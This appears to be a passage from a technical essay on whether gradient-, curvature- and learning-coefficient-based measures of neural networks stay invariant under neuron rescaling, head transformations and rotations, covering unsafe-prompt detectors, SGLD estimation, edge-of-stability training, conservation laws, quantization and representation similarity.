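Several detectors compare gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) applies one of these, GradSafe, to conversations. GradSafe pairs a prompt with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. The score is the cosine similarity between this gradient and the average gradient for known unsafe prompts, using only the weights where the gradients for safe and unsafe prompts differ most.

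The cosine does not correct for differences in scale between weights. Rescaling a neuron can make two perpendicular gradients almost parallel or almost opposite, and it can do the same to two weight updates. Rotating the residual stream preserves cosines between gradients of whole matrices, but it can change the cosines if the detector uses only selected rows or columns.

*Grad Detect* (2026) computes a separate cosine for each layer to detect hallucinations. This removes the effect of the gradient's length, which varies with the length of the text, and of any factor common to a whole layer, but not differences of scale between neurons within the layer. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes ordinary cosines for what it calls "directional bias". It ignores the sign of the similarity and compares each prompt with both safe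 and unsafe references, but ignoring the sign does not undo a rescaling.

A simple fix is to multiply each gradient entry by its weight before taking the cosine. The scaling factors then cancel, as they do in pruning scores based on weight times gradient. Without this fix, a detector may still work well on the model it was calibrated on, but its threshold may be wrong for a copy whose neurons a compression tool has rescaled.

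### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient avoids the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues found by considering only a small ball around the trained weights. It measures how fast the low-loss volume inside this ball shrinks as the tolerance ε falls. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which different weights can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the number λ in

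V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^{m−1},

where V(ε) is the volume in which the loss stays within ε of its minimum, and m is a whole number, often 1.

With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = ½. A direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ contributes ¼, and a direction in which it does not rise contributes nothing. When m = 1, specifying the weights takes about λ more bits each time a small tolerance ε is halved, so a lower λ means a simpler solution.

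Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth change of weights with a smooth inverse preserves λ. Such a change multiplies small volumes by the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant. Near the trained weights this factor lies between two positive constants c₁ and c₂, so the new volume Ṽ satisfies

c₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c₂V(ε).

Multiplying a volume by a constant changes c but not λ, the exponent of ε. Neuron rescalings, head transformations and residual-stream rotations all have smooth inverses, so none of them changes λ.

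For the example network, the loss stays below ε when y is within √(2ε) of 2.3. Near the trained weights, the weights that meet this condition form a slab about 2√(2ε)/‖g‖ thick. The slab is 2.8 times thinner for the twin, whose loss is sharper, but reducing ε a hundredfold makes both slabs ten times thinner. Both networks therefore have λ = ½. Four fully constrained weights would give λ = 2.

The coefficient can still differ between networks that compute the same function if no smooth transformation connects their weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a 2×2 matrix B and then by another, A, and the correct output is always zero. If A is the identity and B is zero, all four entries of B have to stay near zero, so λ = 2. If both matrices are zero, λ is at most 3/2, because some pairs of nonzero matrices arbitrarily close to zero also have a product of zero, and only three directions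 are constrained at those pairs.

Nor does a low λ mean that the function itself is simple. Lau and colleagues give the example

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1,

where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is ½ at w = 1, where the model computes f₁, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes the lookup table. Storing u = w⁸ instead of w would raise the second value to ½. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because w = u^{1/8} is not smooth at zero. The coefficient describes how easily a particular model can represent a function, and Lau and colleagues offer it only in that sense.

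### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues sample weights w near the trained weights w* with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²).

Here n is the number of training examples, β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ sets the strength of a pull towards w*. The estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss from w* to the samples. The sampler takes small gradient steps and adds random noise to each one, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

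The pull uses Euclidean distance and therefore has the same effect as damping. Suppose the loss is quadratic near the minimum and its Hessian has eigenvalues μ_i. The samples then have covariance (nβH + γI)⁻¹, and the estimate is

½ Σ μ_i / (μ_i + δ), with δ = γ/(nβ).

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an equivalent formula. With δ = 10, the estimate is 0.29 for the example network and 0.46 for the twin, exactly half their damped influences. The true value for both is 0.5, and a weak pull brings both estimates close to it. Under a very strong pull, the estimate becomes the trace of the Hessian divided by 2δ, which is sharpness again. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the coefficient with the pull equals the true one under suitable conditions on γ.

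A relative pull would make the estimate invariant to neuron rescaling. With δ = 10, it gives 0.22 for both networks, but this is further from the true value. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) aims for the same kind of invariance in a method that approximates the distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian.

Lau and colleagues tested rescaling on small ReLU networks, as did Furman and Lau (2024) in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They multiplied one layer by a factor and divided the next by it, varying the factor over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates agreed within statistical error. However, they used the known factor to set the sampler's step sizes for each layer by hand, and they note that in practice an algorithm would have to learn them. The test shows that the estimate can be stable under rescaling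 when the step sizes are suitably adjusted, but not that the ordinary sampler achieves this.

Furman and Lau also compared estimates with known values in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers, and found the estimates accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. For nonlinear networks of realistic size, nobody knows the true values. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) computes exact coefficients for models with two parameters, and notes that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge.

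Researchers have since used the same sampler for influence scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with the covariance, over sampled weights, between an example's loss and the output of interest. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses this method to detect inputs that a model processes unusually. When the loss is quadratic and the gradients hardly change over the sampled region, the covariance gives the damped influence with δ = γ/(nβ), up to a constant factor. The method avoids computing a Hessian but still depends on Euclidean distance.

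### Sampler settings in language models

Safety researchers track the coefficient because its estimate sometimes jumps during training as a network forms new internal structure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the validation of this approach as preliminary and mostly limited to small networks. Even in small networks, the estimate depends on the sampler's settings. For one small model, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 after calibrating the sampler, but 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from another model.

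Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when the sampler becomes unstable, because a larger γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss, while a smaller one lets the sampler drift too far. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the minimum and reduces bias, but makes the estimate noisier.

The main evidence that the estimates are useful in larger models comes from *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025). They studied Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using γ = 300 and nβ = 30, which corresponds to δ = 10. They also measured how coarsely they could round each checkpoint's weights before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher estimates needed finer rounding, and the relation was close to linear over much of training (R² ≥ 0.98).

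This is encouraging but doesn't test invariance. The effect of rounding all weights to one grid also depends on how neurons are scaled, so the two measures could agree because both depend on the weights. Both also generally rise during training, which by itself produces a correlation. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true values.

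Ji and colleagues ran the sampler on Pythia 1B, letting it change the weights of either chosen components or the whole model, and checked whether the model still made nearly the same predictions. With standard settings of γ = 100 and nβ = 636, none of the 48 runs preserved the predictions. At the smaller of two step sizes, weights typically moved by about three times their usual size. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient. The sampler's gradient steps had trained the model further on the small set of test texts, so its average loss fell below the starting value.

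Keeping the weights close enough required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss had almost no effect on where the sampler went. Ji and colleagues didn't test the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, but there is reason to doubt those too. A γ of 300 by itself allows each weight a standard deviation of 0.058, more than twice the typical weight of about 0.024 that Ji and colleagues' figures imply for this model.

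For their own estimates, Ji and colleagues used a different sampler and measured steps relative to the typical weight in each matrix. This corrects for exchanges of scale between whole matrices, but not between neurons. On a bracket-matching task, the estimates for the model's 144 attention heads and neuron layers had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of zeroing each component. But they also had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the trace of the Fisher matrix, an ordinary measure of sharpness, so at these settings they added almost nothing to it.

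Repeating the measurement with equal absolute steps for all weights raised the correlation with the effects of zeroing from 0.64 to 0.86, and from 0.16 to 0.56 on brackets in natural text. The model and the zeroing effects were unchanged, but the new steps also had a different overall size, so the metric may not explain the whole increase. The choice of units also affects comparisons over training. For seven components, Ji and colleagues measured the Fisher trace twice at every checkpoint, once using the typical sizes of the final weights and once using those of the current weights. The two curves had a median rank correlation of only 0.60, so some apparent changes in a component's complexity may come from growth in its weights.

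Weakening the pull would remove the dependence on units only if the estimate eventually levelled off. Ji and colleagues used the quadratic formula, which requires no sampling, and found that the estimate kept rising. At the upper end of their range, a hundredfold increase in nβ/γ raised it about fifteenfold. The Fisher matrix had eigenvalues of every size, with no gap between constrained and free directions, so the number of directions counted depended on the settings.

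They also tried a measure that requires no metric on the weights. They multiplied a component's whole output by 1 + s and took the second derivative, at s = 0, of the resulting KL divergence in the predictions. Neuron rescalings and head transformations leave the component's output unchanged, so they cannot change this measure. Changes in the measure between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of zeroing the component, compared with 0.51 for the Fisher trace. Part of this advantage comes from how the measure is defined, because zeroing a component is the same operation with s = −1. The measure also does not capture how many weight directions the data constrain, which is what the learning coefficient is meant to count.

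## When a measure should depend on the weights

The example network y = 2·ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(3x) and its rescaled version give the same output on every input, but further training affects them differently. Predicting the effect of training therefore takes a measure that can have different values for the two networks, and requiring every measure to be invariant would rule out such measures.

Suppose the first neuron's outgoing weight is half a percent too large in both networks, so that both return 2.31 at x = 1 instead of the target 2.3. Gradient descent subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is the step size. If e is the output error and g the vector of derivatives of the output, the gradient of the loss is e·g. One step therefore changes the output by about −η‖g‖²e, and the error becomes

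e → (1 − η‖g‖²)·e.

The error shrinks only if ‖g‖² is below 2/η. ‖g‖² is also the sharpness here, about 14.01 for the example network and 109.05 for the twin, so the step size η must be below about 0.143 for the example network and 0.018 for the twin. With η = 0.05, each step multiplies the error by about 0.30 in the example network and −4.45 in the twin. The example network soon returns to 2.3. The twin overshoots further each time, and after seven steps both its incoming weights are negative. Its output for positive inputs is then 0 and the gradient is zero, so training cannot correct the error.

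A step size only slightly above the limit does less harm. With η = 0.02, the twin's error grows to about 7 over some 40 steps and then decays. The twin eventually computes 2.3x again, but with a sharpness of about 90, below the limit of 100 for this step size.

### The edge of stability

Real networks behave more like this second case. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with gradient descent on the whole training set at once. The sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. With extremely small steps, the sharpness of one image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. With ordinary steps, it rose to 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuated but fell over longer periods. When they cut the step size partway through training, the sharpness immediately began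 to rise towards the new limit. They could not explain why the sharpness rises. It does not level off in this way when each step uses only a small batch of examples, although step size and batch size still influence it.

There is now a good account of why training does not blow up. Suppose the weights jump back and forth by a distance σ on either side of a point, along the direction of greatest curvature. The average gradient over the two positions is approximately

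∇L + ½σ²∇λ_max,

where λ_max is the sharpness. The second term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and it gets stronger as the jumps get bigger. "Central flow" uses this to describe the average path of training as gradient descent that may not enter regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extend it to Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, and show that it averages over both the jumps and the slower changes in their size. *Edge Flow* (2026) follows those slower changes, so it also reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches the limit. The evidence comes mostly from small networks. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) warns that the method loses accuracy at large step sizes and may not work well with ReLU.

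For larger models, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues use critical sharpness in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss. Computing it takes five or six runs of the model and no second derivatives. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, critical sharpness fell early in training and rose for the rest of it. They observed the edge of stability itself in smaller GPT-style models trained with Adam and weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step).

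With Adam, the relevant sharpness is the sharpness of the Hessian after rescaling each weight by Adam's step size for that weight. This is not invariant either, because neuron rescaling divides the curvature along an incoming weight by c² but the gradient sizes that Adam uses by only c. The limit is also inexact. *The Road Taken* (2026) finds large violations that depend on the optimizer, and suggests measuring the curvature along the update taken instead of the largest curvature.

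Kalra and colleagues also measured how large a step on new training data OLMo-2 could take before its loss on the original data rose. They then trained it on mixtures of mathematics and original data. Scores on school mathematics improved most with steps larger than this limit, while scores on general knowledge held up best with steps within it. The measure indicated a mixture with about 70 percent original data, and the best compromise in the experiment had about 60 percent. An invariant measure could not have provided this guidance for every equivalent copy of the model, because the copies would have different limits.

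How fast a model learns during fine-tuning also depends on its starting weights. With very small steps, the twin's output moves towards a new target 7.8 times as fast as the example network's (109.05/14.01 ≈ 7.8). But a measure has to depend on the weights in the same way as the process it predicts. A test like VISAGE, which scales its noise to each layer, makes the twin look more robust than the example network, although gradient descent changes the twin faster. Starting weights that slow down fine-tuning do not guarantee safety. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that resistance to fine-tuning obtained by slowing convergence has fundamental limits.

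### Which of the equivalent weights training reaches

Some defenders of non-invariant measures might reply that training never produces anything like the reparameterized network. If training always produced the same one of the equivalent sets of weights, the others would hardly matter.

There is something to this. Let w be a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias, and v its outgoing weights. As with pruning scores, weight times gradient has the same sum over both, so w·∂L/∂w = v·∂L/∂v. Under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, each weight moves at minus its gradient, so

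d/dt (‖w‖² − ‖v‖²) = −2w·∂L/∂w + 2v·∂L/∂v = 0.

The difference between the squared incoming and outgoing weights therefore never changes. It is 1 − 4 = −3 for the example network's first neuron and 100 − 0.04 = 99.96 for the twin's, so gradient flow cannot turn one into the other. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this and similar laws from the network's symmetries.

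Weight decay of strength λ adds −λw and −λv to the rates of change of a neuron's incoming weights w and outgoing weights v. The difference ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² then shrinks as e^(−2λt), and the neuron approaches balance, where ‖w‖ = ‖v‖. In a balanced network, the path product ‖w‖·‖v‖ equals ‖w‖², so ranking neurons by the size of their incoming weights gives the same order as ranking them by path product. The balanced version of the example network has incoming weights of 1.41 and 0.55, so the first neuron, which supplies most of the output, now ranks first.

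A similar law holds for attention. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, show that gradient flow keeps W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ constant in each head, and that with weight decay this matrix goes to zero. That would settle a question the function leaves open. Suppose a head without RoPE is balanced, so that both products equal an invertible matrix M. A head transformation Λ keeps the head balanced only if

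(ΛᵀΛ) M (ΛᵀΛ) = M.

The only positive definite solution is ΛᵀΛ = I, so Λ must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Cosines between keys are therefore the same in all balanced versions of the head, although a general head transformation can change them almost arbitrarily.

The remaining rotations are symmetries without a conservation law. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) proves that independent conservation laws always come with independent symmetries, but not the other way round. A head of size 64 has 4,096 independent symmetries for its queries and keys but only 2,080 independent entries in the conserved matrix, because that matrix is symmetric.

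Weight decay can bring a trained network to balance, but sometimes only slowly. Kunin and colleagues found that their formula, which also allows for finite steps, matched an image classifier nearly perfectly, and that the difference vanished when weight decay was strong enough. But at the step size of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001 used in one of their experiments, weight decay alone would take about 35,000 steps to halve the difference. Finite steps can also shrink it. For a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight and an input of 1, each step multiplies w² − v² by exactly 1 − η²e². The twin trained with η = 0.02 became flatter this way, as its first neuron's difference fell from 99.96 to about 82. The randomness of small batches also acts like weight decay, according to *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), but it balances the norms only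 approximately.

For language models the argument is much weaker, because Adam breaks these laws. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they found no conserved quantity except when each layer is a single number. Kim found that whole matrices in public models have similar scales, which is encouraging but does not show that individual neurons are balanced. Comparing ‖w‖ and ‖v‖ for every neuron would check this directly. Balancing the neurons before measuring is also easy, and it makes any measure invariant to neuron rescaling because every rescaled copy of a ReLU network then has the same weights. Relying on training to balance them is riskier, since a compression tool may later change the scales.

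### Rounding and preferred axes

Rounding weights or activations to a few digits also depends on the coordinates. A simple 4-bit scheme stores each number as a whole multiple, from −7 to 7, of a step chosen so that the largest number just fits. For the activation vector (14, 0.9, −0.8, 0.7) the step is 2, so the last three numbers all become 0, and the squared error is 1.94. One rotation turns this vector into (7.4, 5.8, 7.5, 7.3). The step is now about 1.07, and the squared error falls to 0.25.

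QuaRot and SpinQuant, two compression methods from 2024, rotate a model's activations before rounding them to reduce the rounding error. QuaRot uses random rotations, while SpinQuant learns which rotations to use. A measure of how well a model tolerates rounding should therefore depend on a quantity that rotation changes, such as the size of the largest coordinate relative to the rest.

These large coordinates seem to come partly from the optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Suppose it reduces a gradient of (3, 1) to its signs, (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, take the signs there and rotate back, the step becomes (1.41, 0). Plain gradient descent would take the same step in both cases. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that optimizers like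 Adam give transformers a few extremely large activations. The paper's alternative, OrthoAdam, tracks the gradients in rotated coordinates, and the large activations almost disappear.

Interpretability researchers call a set of axes privileged if the network or its training treats them differently from other directions. ReLU privileges the neurons' axes, because a rotation that mixes neurons changes the function. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, the architecture privileges nothing, so any preference has to come from training. Several experiments show that Adam has one:

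- In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates changed the matrix that Adam learned by about a third of its size. Gradient descent learned the same matrix up to rounding error.
- *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse with Adam after a rotation of its parameters.
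- DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, show that even a small rotation of the data can make Adam learn a worse classifier than gradient descent, where it would otherwise learn a better one.

However, the effect varies with the task. In the matrix experiment, the rotated runs recovered the right answer about as well as the others on average. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* found that an image network, ResNet-50, trained equally well after rotation, while transformers did not. McCann found that separately trained residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation, which is also evidence against a strong preference for the axes, at least in the small models tested.

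Researchers also debate whether interpretability should do without preferred coordinates altogether. If any smooth, reversible change of coordinates is allowed at every layer, the derivative of one layer with respect to the previous one can become any matrix of the same rank, so only the rank is left to measure near a given input. Sparsity, which many researchers hope to find inside networks, is then uninformative, because some choice of coordinates makes every layer sparse. Researchers who accept this argument have looked for a reason to prefer some coordinates, and have suggested the data, the random starting weights and the training process. The usual answer is the architecture, especially activation functions such as ReLU. The data are a less likely source, since the first weight matrix can scramble the input's coordinates, although it cannot scramble the order of the tokens in a text.

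### Facts about one set of weights

Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training returns one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact even if equivalent sets have different geometry. They accept this, but reply that the fact is about those weights and the procedure that produced them. They argue that anyone who attributes it to something more general should first show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, and add that researchers rarely do this.

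A measure used to support a general claim, such as a claim that refusals in language models have a certain geometry, should be stable across training runs. An engineer who is about to round or fine-tune one particular file doesn't need that stability. Stability across runs also doesn't guarantee invariance. A hundred runs may give the same result because they all used Adam with the same settings, and the measurement can still change when somebody rotates or rescales a finished model. Someone who sets an alarm threshold on the original model and uses it on a compressed copy needs invariance as well as stability.

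### Too much invariance

It is also easy to make a measure that is invariant but useless. For example, a measure that gives every network the score 7 passes every invariance test. Yao and colleagues note that one can always satisfy their conditions by weakening the claim. Their rule that a claim is stronger if it holds under more transformations makes sense for comparing versions of one informative claim, but it does not make the constant score informative.

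Less obvious cases occur among measures of how similar two networks' activations are. Some researchers have argued that such measures should not change when the activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix, since the next layer could undo the multiplication. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows where this fails. Let X and Y be tables of activations with n inputs as rows and d coordinates as columns, where n is at most d and the rows of each table are linearly independent. Extending the rows of each table to a basis of d vectors and mapping one basis onto the other gives an invertible matrix A with XA = Y, so a measure with this invariance must treat X and Y as the same representation.

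One network may give two inputs the activations (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), which are almost parallel, while another gives them (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. A fully invariant measure gives the same result for both networks. With 4,096 coordinates, the same problem arises for any set of up to 4,096 inputs whose activations are linearly independent. Using more inputs removes the problem, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers of image networks have more neurons than the training set has images.

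One objection to measures that are invariant to every invertible matrix is that training is not. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, so the amount of variation along a direction carries information that such a measure discards. The architecture may not allow all of these transformations either. The residual stream of a model with RMSNorm allows only rotation and uniform scaling, so a measure invariant to every invertible matrix also ignores differences that those two could not have produced.
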